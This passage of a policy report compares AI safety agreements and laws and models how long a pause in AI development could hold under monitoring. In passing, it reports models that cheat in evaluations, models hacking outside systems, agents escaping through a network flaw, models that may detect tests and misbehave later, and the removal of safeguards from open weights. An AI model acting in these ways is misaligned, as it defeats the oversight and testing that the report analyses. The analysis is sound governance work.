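The main American agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

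1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive reports from all the others.

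Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way. But accountants follow common rules about what the accounts must show, and in the United States a public body inspects the auditors of listed companies. The accord has no common rules for controls and no public body to inspect the auditors. Each company chooses its own controls and its own auditor, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls if they worked as it intended.

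The signatories could fill this gap later, since they agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They also accepted that turning the commitments into law might eventually make sense. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements for now, and that Trump told reporters AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

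### The Paris Declaration

On November 9, nine governments and nine companies signed a more detailed text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The governments include Britain, France, Japan and Canada, and the companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI.

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They would publish the results that are safe to share in a standard format, so that people can compare them, and build a public collection of testing methods. Developers promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible if AI causes large-scale damage across borders.

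Covering internal use is an important step, but the promises about outside evaluation are weaker. Developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company that gives outside evaluators no access today could argue that it already complies.

### The United States and China

At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in the new working groups. Officials still have to decide how the channel will work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other.

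It is also unclear whether the dialogue met on time. In their statements, the United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews. Trump and Xi discussed AI themselves in Shenzhen on November 19, but the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the dialogue.

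After their summit, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured minimum guardrails for AI. But the two leaders had not discussed what the minimum should be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). So both governments accept the idea of a baseline, but neither has publicly said what it would put in a joint one. They could do so at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

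### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to agree on a common set of principles. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. His office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

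The G20 is a better forum than Paris for reaching Washington and Beijing, but it normally works by consensus, so either government could weaken or block the text. Its declarations also have no legal force. Leaders usually hold their summit late in the year, which would leave only a few months before March 2028, when OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. If other governments reasoned the same way, domestic controls would wait for an international text that might not be legally binding.

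The table compares these four efforts. None of them is legally binding.

| Element | White House accord | Paris Declaration | US–China agreement | Manchester Compact (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies monitor their own models for serious threats | Common evaluation framework; developers disclose known risks | Talks on risks and benefits | Disclosure of risks |
| Internal controls | Monitoring, an internal checking team and a board committee | Shutdown mechanisms, including for training and internal use | None | Human oversight |
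| Outside audit | Yes, by an auditor the company selects | Yes, where "appropriate and proportionate" | None | Independent checks |
| Incident reporting | To the company's board | Shared alerts between companies and governments | A channel between governments | Disclosure of incidents |
| Capability limits | None | None | None | None announced |
| Enforcement | None | None | None | None announced |

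The row on capability limits is empty, although 16 companies promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. The signatories included Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai. Each company set its own thresholds and nobody enforced them. Anthropic dropped its own, stricter promise in February. The Paris Declaration mentions the Seoul commitments as groundwork but does not repeat the promise to stop.

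### Laws that already bind developers

Three laws cover much of the same ground, and their requirements are compulsory.

| Element | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models; the European Commission can enforce these rules from August 2026 |
| Risk assessment | Publish a safety framework; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Publish a safety framework | Evaluate the most capable models and assess systemic risks |
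| Internal controls | Follow the published framework; protect whistleblowers | Follow the published framework | Reduce systemic risks and secure the model |
| Outside audit | Not compulsory, but companies must disclose any outside assessment | Not compulsory | Expected in most cases under a code of practice |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
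| Capability limits | None; companies define their own thresholds | None | No fixed limit, but the Commission can order a model off the market |
| Enforcement | Fines up to $1 million per violation | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU law is the strictest. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Companies that put a model on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay does not change frontier developers' duties.

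The Act mainly covers models companies put on the European market, so it is weaker on models they keep for their own research. California's law is better here because it makes large developers tell the state about catastrophic risks from internal use. But the state has no power to stop a company from using a risky model internally.

China also has binding rules. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Officials therefore already check many models before release, which American regulators cannot require. But the rules mostly cover content and data, and they exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they could fail to cover a model automating AI research inside a Chinese company.

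In the United States, Congress could replace the state laws with a national one. Besides OpenAI's June proposal, Khan mentions a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has advantages no company can match, such as access to classified intelligence and secure computing, and the ability to coordinate with other countries. This is a good argument for federal testing, and a national law would also spare companies from having to follow different rules in different states.

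But a national law could also lower the baseline. The White House's proposal would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress overrode those laws before setting national requirements at least as strict, American developers would have fewer binding duties than they have now.

### Competition law

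Felstead's warning that competition law might prevent a coordinated pause applies to some parts of a baseline much more than others. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts condemn most agreements between rivals to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Arguing that an agreement makes people safer does not help much. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete for work on price, rejecting its defence that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

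The suspicion has some basis. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the largest American car makers, alleging that they had agreed to share pollution-control technology and used the agreement to delay installing it. They settled later that year without admitting the charge. AI companies that agreed on a common pace might likewise be tempted to use the agreement to justify doing too little.

Competition law is only a small obstacle to most of the baseline, including audits and incident reports, but it is a serious obstacle to agreements to slow AI development. Companies can usually share information about security incidents or develop common tests, as long as they don't also discuss prices or future products. The White House accord is fairly safe legally because each company applies the controls to its own models. A joint limit on training, or a joint delay before release, would be much riskier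 because it would reduce what customers can buy.

The simplest remedy is for the government to impose the limit by law, so that companies have nothing to agree on. Short of that, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. An answer takes time, and a favourable one does not stop state governments or customers from suing. The Defense Production Act offers more protection because it allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements and gives companies a defence if somebody sues them for taking part. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Officials would have to supervise an AI agreement closely, which would partly meet Sacks's objection that an exemption would create a cartel.

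### Investors and stock-market listings

Investors can make caution expensive even when the law allows it. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If a training delay reduced the value of a $2 trillion company by just 1%, its shareholders would lose $20 billion. That is 20,000 times the largest Californian fine for a single violation, so the company would need a strong reason besides the fine to accept the delay.

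Altman said in September that OpenAI would postpone its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". It was then reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Private investors can be more patient than public shareholders, but they also expect a return, possibly before the next fundraising round. On the day of the White House accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking into outside systems. OpenAI was still private when this happened, so staying off the stock market is not much of a safeguard.

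A stock market listing can help a little. A listed company has to tell investors about serious risks to its business, and they could sue if it misled them, for example by exaggerating how well its AI controls worked. However, securities law protects investors' money, and a company can comply by disclosing a danger without reducing it.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which lets their directors weigh the public good against profit. The directors may still be reluctant to delay a model when a rival is about to release a similar one. A binding baseline would help them delay a release more than a change in their legal duties would, because investors have less reason to punish a delay that every competitor shares.

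### Mistrust and the security cost of openness

American and Chinese leaders often say similar things about AI safety and then act like rivals. In Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, Xinhua reported. He also used the meeting to press Trump on Taiwan. Three days earlier, the United States had announced further restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. In early October, within a week of the Washington summit, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

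The rivalry has been American policy for some time. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the administration's July 2025 action plan described AI as a race for global dominance and favoured a hands-off approach to win it. China's 2023 *Global AI Governance Initiative* opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. Beijing could easily object to both American chip controls and a baseline drafted by democracies on those grounds.

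Each government would also have to reveal something in order to show that it was complying. A report that AI agents escaped through a flaw in a company's network tells hostile hackers where to look. A detailed result from a test of cyberattacks may show what the country's intelligence services can do. The elements of a baseline differ greatly in how much they expose:

| What one government tells the other | What the other could learn from it |
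|---|---|
| A serious incident has happened and is under control | Very little |
| A model has passed or failed an agreed test | A rough idea of the developer's progress |
| How the incident happened | A weakness it could attack, until somebody fixes it |
| Full test results and training records | Military capabilities and trade secrets |

Governments could begin with short notices and share technical details only after engineers fix the flaw. Software companies already handle newly discovered security holes this way.

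Experts can prepare some of this outside official talks. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends bringing more scientists into unofficial dialogues, including those that officials attend in a private capacity. It suggests a leading role for American national laboratories such as Sandia, whose Cooperative Monitoring Center would help with outreach. American and Chinese scientists could, for instance, try a joint test on an old model that holds no secrets. The paper also proposes working with Britain and Japan if cooperation with China proves impossible. This would be worthwhile but would do little to widen the baseline, because Britain and Japan have already signed the Paris Declaration.

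Diplomats also tend to choose easier subjects. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that farm trade was simpler to advance than AI or chips and could build trust between the United States and China. He may be right about trust, but farm trade and AI compete for the same leaders' time, and if AI comes last on the agenda, the months spent on trade leave less lead time for building AI controls.

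### Disagreement over what to measure

A baseline needs a common way to decide which models it covers and whether they pass. The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over perplexity shows how hard it can be to agree on one, even for two American companies that both want limits.

Existing laws differ on which models they cover. California's law covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with the heaviest duties for those earning more than $500 million a year. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. DeepSeek-R1 was near the frontier in 2025, but its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so it would fall below both thresholds. The European Commission can also add models below its threshold if they are capable enough, which is a sensible precaution because the computation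 needed for a given capability keeps falling.

Secrecy makes agreement harder. A June 2026 executive order set up classified benchmarking of AI models (AGORA, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). The voluntary framework for federal reviews that supports the order was also confidential, and in September advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the tests are secret, foreign governments cannot adopt them and American citizens cannot judge whether they are strict enough.

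Governments have good reason to keep some of a test secret. A detailed test for biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon, and developers could train their models on published questions. Governments could publish the method, the pass mark and a few harmless examples, and withhold the other questions. The Paris signatories have agreed to share methods and non-sensitive results, and point to an existing international network of evaluators that could do much of this work. If the United States joined, its testers could use the shared method for most risks and keep only the most dangerous parts classified.

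### Developers outside the agreements

Thirteen companies signed the White House accord or the Paris Declaration, but only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. Google, Meta, xAI and the American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris Declaration. Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, signed neither agreement, nor did any Chinese developer.

Such gaps matter more as the outsiders catch up. Moonshot's best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier in early December, so a safety rule that only American companies follow might protect people for about that long. After that, anyone could download a similar model from a developer that had not accepted the rule.

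Even when a developer is careful, other people can edit an open model's weights so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, a technique called abliteration. In the Paris declaration, the developers who signed acknowledge this risk and want to address it without losing the benefits of open models for research, but they do not explain how. A common baseline cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied, but it could require developers to test how a model behaves after somebody has removed its safeguards, and to leave the most dangerous knowledge out of training. Moonshot has done some of this voluntarily by removing cyberattack material, so at least one Chinese company may be closer to a common practice than the lists of signatories suggest.

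Governments can reach outsiders through the market. The EU law applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. A company can avoid the law by staying out of Europe, but it would lose many customers. Data centres and Hugging Face, which hosts many open models and signed in Paris, could refuse models that lack a safety report. Users could then get the models from somewhere less strict, though most businesses would probably not bother. These measures work well against companies that want to sell their products, but poorly against a company that uses a dangerous model only internally.

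### What public opinion can change

In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. A politician who supports a baseline is therefore unlikely to lose many votes by appearing to slow AI down.

Public concern can most easily change domestic law. Agreement between voters of both parties could help a bill from the new Democratic majority in the House become law under a divided government. That agreement also makes it harder for Congress to override the state laws without offering something in return. Companies pay attention to public concern too, because they need customers' trust and, in Anthropic's case, have to warn shareholders about anything that might damage the business.

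But the poll did not ask people to choose between a treaty, outside audits and stricter liability. People who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about their jobs, their children or their electricity bills, and a rule about testing for misalignment would address none of these. Some might change their minds if a slowdown meant giving up a useful product or letting China take the lead. American opinion may help determine whether the United States adopts a baseline, but it has little influence in Beijing and cannot make an unreliable test work.

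### What would count as a real baseline

A baseline is real if it makes the least careful leading developer change what it does. The White House accord does not clearly pass this test. Google and xAI signed it, and each has a model that cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's runs. The accord requires them to fix any problems their auditors find, but it does not specify how much cheating counts as a problem.

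A stronger version could still be short. Every leading developer would have its models tested before using them widely inside the company, and again before release. Independent evaluators would run the same tests everywhere and keep some questions hidden. A model that failed would stay out of wider use until its developer had fixed it. Companies would report serious incidents to their own government within 72 hours, as New York's law will soon require, and that government would send a short notice to the other governments. National laws would impose fines large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the rules.

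China and the United States could each enforce these rules on their own companies, so neither would have to admit the other's inspectors at first, but each would have to trust the other's regulators. They could check the results for open-weight models themselves, because anyone can download the model and repeat the test, and could do nearly the same for closed models that the public can use. They could not do this for models that companies keep to themselves, which are the most likely to speed up AI research, so they would eventually need inspectors or monitoring equipment for those.

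This baseline would not satisfy people who want a halt, since AI could keep becoming more capable as long as it passed the tests. But it would make developers wait when their controls were not ready, and it would not first require agreement on how intelligent AI may become. The rule would work only as well as the tests, and models that can detect a test might pass it and misbehave later. Governments would also have to choose a pass mark. If they allowed cheating in up to 10% of Gray Swan's runs, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon would pass, and Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would have to wait.

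## How long an agreement would hold once signed

The temptation to break a signed agreement may grow with time. This matters most for a pause in AI development, because a country that secretly continued might gain a lead its rival could never close. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a common criticism that AI agreements are unstable because the reward for defecting is too great.

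A breakout is a secret advance by a party that has promised restraint. The response window is the time a country has to detect a breakout and respond before losing its advantage. If the window is long, inspectors have a good chance of catching a breakout while the other country can still respond. But the window can shrink even when both countries keep their promises, because factories keep making chips. Gan modelled how quickly this could happen if a leading country and a follower six months behind agreed to pause for three years.

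### How long a follower needs to catch up

Suppose the leader stops and the follower carries on. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. If its own research runs at a steady speed, it catches up in

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

T* is the catch-up time in months, and G is the gap in capability when the leader stops. Each month, the follower's own research adds an amount a to its capability, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap.

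For example, let the gap be 100 points, a be 3.4 points a month and δ be 0.133. At first the follower gains 3.4 points a month from research and 13.3 from diffusion, or 16.7 in total. It would close the gap in six months at that speed, so we describe it as six months behind. But diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn from the leader. When 20 points remain, diffusion adds only 2.7 points a month, so the follower gains 6.1 in total. The formula gives a catch-up time of (1/0.133) × ln(1 + 13.3/3.4), or about 12 months.

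The 12 months are an assumption of the model. Lifland and colleagues estimated that China was four to eight months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress came from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Gan chose the rate of diffusion from leader to follower to fit those estimates. In the full model, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start, but nobody has measured the real share.

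### Why the response window shrinks

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same while their computing power grows. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that broke out of the pause after one year would therefore do its own research twice as fast as at the start, and after two years four times as fast. In the example, the follower's own research speed, a, would rise from 3.4 points a month to 6.8 after one year and 13.6 after two. Its catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about 8 and then about 5.

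The full model, in which research also speeds up as the follower's AI improves, gives 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. An inspection system that was fast enough at the start of the pause could therefore become too slow. If inspectors needed ten months to detect a breakout, they would be in time at the start, but a year later the follower would have caught up before they noticed.

### When both countries would still rather cooperate

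A country will keep to the pause only if it expects to do better that way than by cheating. Gan gives each country the same four payoffs:

| What the country does | What its rival does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 2.5 |
| Breaks out undetected | Pauses | 3.2 |
| Races | Races | 1.0 |
| Waits | Advances | 0.6 |

In these payoffs, survival is worth 1 and full control over the outcome is worth 4. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out and takes it all. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if neither country develops AI, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation, in which both pause, is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out.

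Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Monitoring can change this if it is good enough to deter a breakout. Let m be the rate at which inspectors detect a breakout in progress, in findings per month, and w the response window in months. The chance that a breakout escapes detection during the window is e^(−mw). If inspectors do detect it, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up racing. Cheating does not pay as long as

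3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which simplifies to m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or about 0.383/w. A shorter window therefore calls for more monitoring.

Both countries also have to accept the monitoring. It lowers each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the number of findings per month. Before that reduction, cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.0556, findings per month.

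Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least

ln(2.2/1.5) ÷ (1.5/27) ≈ 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. The next table compares it with the follower's catch-up time as the pause goes on.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring (racing is worth 1.0) | Findings per month needed | What both countries prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
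| Start | 12 | 1.64 | 0.032 | Cooperating |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | 0.044 | Cooperating |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 0.054 | Cooperating |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | 0.067 | Racing |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

Deterrence in this sense gives weak protection. At the start of the pause, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time to make cheating unattractive, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government might reasonably want the chance of successful cheating to be below 10%. That would require a rate of about 0.19 findings per month (ln(10)/12), roughly three and a half times the most that either country would pay for in the model.

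### What makes the agreement last longer or shorter

The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how quickly a country can restart its programme.

| Change to the main example | Shortest catch-up time that works (months) | Cooperation lasts until month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
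| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never starts |

In this model, the follower normally does less safety research than the leader. If the agreement required the follower to match the leader, and inspectors checked that it did, the risk during a three-year pause would fall by about a third. Gan applies this reduction to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. A country could still break out just as fast, but it would have more to lose by trying.

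The 31.8 months for half-price monitoring cover nearly all of the dangerous period, because only 4.2 months of the pause then remain and the leader would restart on schedule before a secret programme could catch up. By the same reasoning, a pause of just under 26 months could run to its end even at the full price, because 6.89 months or less would remain after month 18.9. This assumes that a breakout is worthwhile only if it overtakes the leader, although a follower might also gain by narrowing the gap. On these figures, the year or two that Amodei hopes for is much easier to sustain than Plan A's five-year pause.

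The method of enforcement can delay a country's response to cheating. Governments could build the limits into the chips, so that the hardware blocks forbidden work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a country planning to cheat could secretly develop a way around them. After detecting the cheating, the other country might need longer to unlock its own chips, and the cheating country would extend its lead in the meantime. In the model, a two-month delay shortens the agreement by eight months.

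### Why equal rivals have less time

A follower with as much compute as the leader is a greater threat, even if it is six months behind. Gan calculates that it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 by doing its own research, which does not slow down as the gap closes. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original price of monitoring, the two countries could never sustain an agreement, but at half that price they could at least start one, because they would need a window of only 3.45 months.

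If the countries are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. How long the agreement holds then depends on how large a lead that country needs to win. If a six-month lead is enough, the agreement cannot start at the original price. If it needs a lead equal to a year of full-speed progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4.

An agreement can also end sooner if the two sides expect unequal shares of control from a race. If the leader expects 55% instead of half, the follower has less to gain from sharing power and more to gain from a breakout, and the agreement stops holding at month 10.8 instead of month 18.9.

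This creates a problem for plans to make a deal more attractive by helping China catch up. A smaller gap might make Beijing more willing to sign, but it would also leave Washington less time to respond to a breakout. American chip controls give Washington more time to respond, but they also give China another reason to distrust the agreement.

### How much the model can show

Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The results also depend on the assumed risks. If the game used the simulated risks of 80% for a race and 2.3% for a mutual three-year pause, the leader would at first prefer waiting to racing after a breakout, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research makes a race less deadly over time, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If full-speed development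 carried a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, the countries would gain so little from cooperating that the agreement would fail almost immediately.

Another assumption is that the window for detecting a breakout by the leader stays at 12 months throughout the pause. If it also shrank as compute grew, cooperation could end at month 12.4. The exact dates are therefore very uncertain, but the reason for the decline is much less so. As long as a secret programme can use the extra compute, it will need less time to catch up.

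The game also assumes that being overtaken is a decisive loss, which may be wrong. Gan simulates a follower that breaks out at the start while the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower overtakes, but it has nobody ahead to learn from, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. The leader restarts and still becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The breakout therefore succeeds only if a temporary lead is valuable even if the leader finishes first, perhaps because the follower can use its AI to disable the leader's data centres.

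Real inspectors would also have a harder job than those in the model, whose findings are always true and public. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether a country had started a dangerous AI programme. While they argued, the time left to respond would be running out. A false alarm could also end an agreement that nobody had broken. The critic wanted rules for settling such disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that research transparency and a credible threat would improve on the present situation even without such rules. That may be true, but it would not make a disputed finding any clearer.

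The model covers only two countries and one decision at a time. A third country could make the agreement less stable, while the prospect of renewing it could make cooperation more attractive. Even in this simple version, racing remains an equilibrium because neither country gains by pausing alone if it expects the other to advance, however good the monitoring is. Fudenberg and Koh found the same problem between companies. An agreement could therefore hold under Gan's conditions, but a government would still need some reason to trust that its rival wanted it to hold.

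### Limiting the growth of chips

The most direct remedy is to stop the buildup of compute. If the follower's compute stayed constant, its research would not speed up, and in the simple formula its catch-up time would stay at 12 months for as long as the pause lasted.

Gan treats compute growth as an outside input and does not model a mutual cap on chips. In the model, if compute doubled every three months, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. In a separate calculation, halving the growth of research capacity for the follower alone lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Neither result shows what both countries would give up under a cap or whether they would accept one.

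Compute may also grow more slowly than the model assumes, which is a doubling every six months, or fourfold growth a year. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027. At that rate, cooperation in the simple formula would end at about month 28 instead of about month 17. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimated that every tenfold increase in scale would add about a year to the time companies need to build new capacity. Growth might therefore slow without a treaty, but governments could not rely on this during a pause.

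Forethought gives another reason for a cap. In the Plan A scenario, compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040, which would leave no time to negotiate a response.

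This is why the AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed American data centres, China would have to expect to lose its own. The United States might already have copied its best models to a safe place, in which case China would suffer enormous economic damage without making the race even. A government might reasonably hesitate for a few days, which could be too long.

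Forethought leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could later allow more chips if that proved safer, whereas few would agree to destroy valuable data centres already built. But software is easier to steal and to use in secret than a data centre. More efficient models may also reason in ways that people cannot read, while larger models can more easily write out their reasoning in ordinary language.

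A cap would also make hidden chips more important. Suppose a country hides 100,000 chips when the world has 10 million. They are 1% of the total, and a cap would keep them at that share, whereas they would fall to 0.1% if the legal stock grew to 100 million. A cap slows a breakout that uses declared data centres, but it also prevents law-abiding countries from outgrowing a secret project, so it would have to come with a thorough search for existing chips.

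*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post, suggests basing all the limits on how long a breakout would take. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the post proposes a target of two to three years, so that governments would probably still have at least one year if the estimate was wrong. They could allow stronger models with fewer chips, or weaker models with more. Governments would tighten the limits if somebody leaked a more efficient algorithm.

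This would prevent the response window from shrinking, if somebody could estimate it. The post also suggests destroying the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6, so that a cheat would have to start from a weaker model. But inspectors would struggle to prove that nobody had kept a copy. People can also download open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed ones, so destroying the closed models would not add years to the time a cheat needs. Most of the extra time would have to come from limits on chips and research.

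### Leaving an agreement openly

A country can leave an agreement openly, as the United States did when it left the Iran deal in 2018, less than three years after it was signed. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines how governments might end or relax a cap on the compute used to train AI. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, that a few less capable countries stay outside, and that the signatories cannot shut down one another's data centres. The main penalty for leaving is then a loss of reputation, which may not deter a government that expects a decisive advantage.

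Finke considers START perhaps the closest precedent. The treaty had a 15-year term and allowed a five-year extension. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. Other arms treaties have similar clauses, and governments have used them.

| Agreement | Term | Notice for withdrawal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 15 years, with a 5-year extension possible | 6 months | Later treaties replaced it |
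| New START | 10 years, with up to 5 more | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Paris Agreement | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 5 years, with a 2-year extension possible | 4 months | — |

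Finke concludes that START and the other treaties mainly set out how a country can leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. None includes a test for when it is no longer needed. An AI agreement needs such a test more than most, because its signatories would be giving up large benefits and would want to know when they could pursue them again.

Finke rates seven possible conditions for relaxing or ending the limits. The ratings cover how well each condition shows that the risks are under control (accuracy), how easily everyone can tell whether it has been met (verifiability), how much freedom governments keep (sovereignty), and how well earlier treaties support the idea (precedent).

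| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limits | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
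| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | — | — | High | Medium |

A fixed end date is easy to check, but the risks may be as serious on that day as they were at the start. Developers could prepare to resume at full speed and lobby governments not to renew the agreement. The agreement could instead end after a period without incidents, but such a period is weak evidence that more capable AI would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident.

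Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for relaxing a treaty's limits, but it is hard to test. Finke describes an experiment in which people tried to make a protected model produce harmful answers. In 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that counted the first result as a pass would have relaxed its limits too soon.

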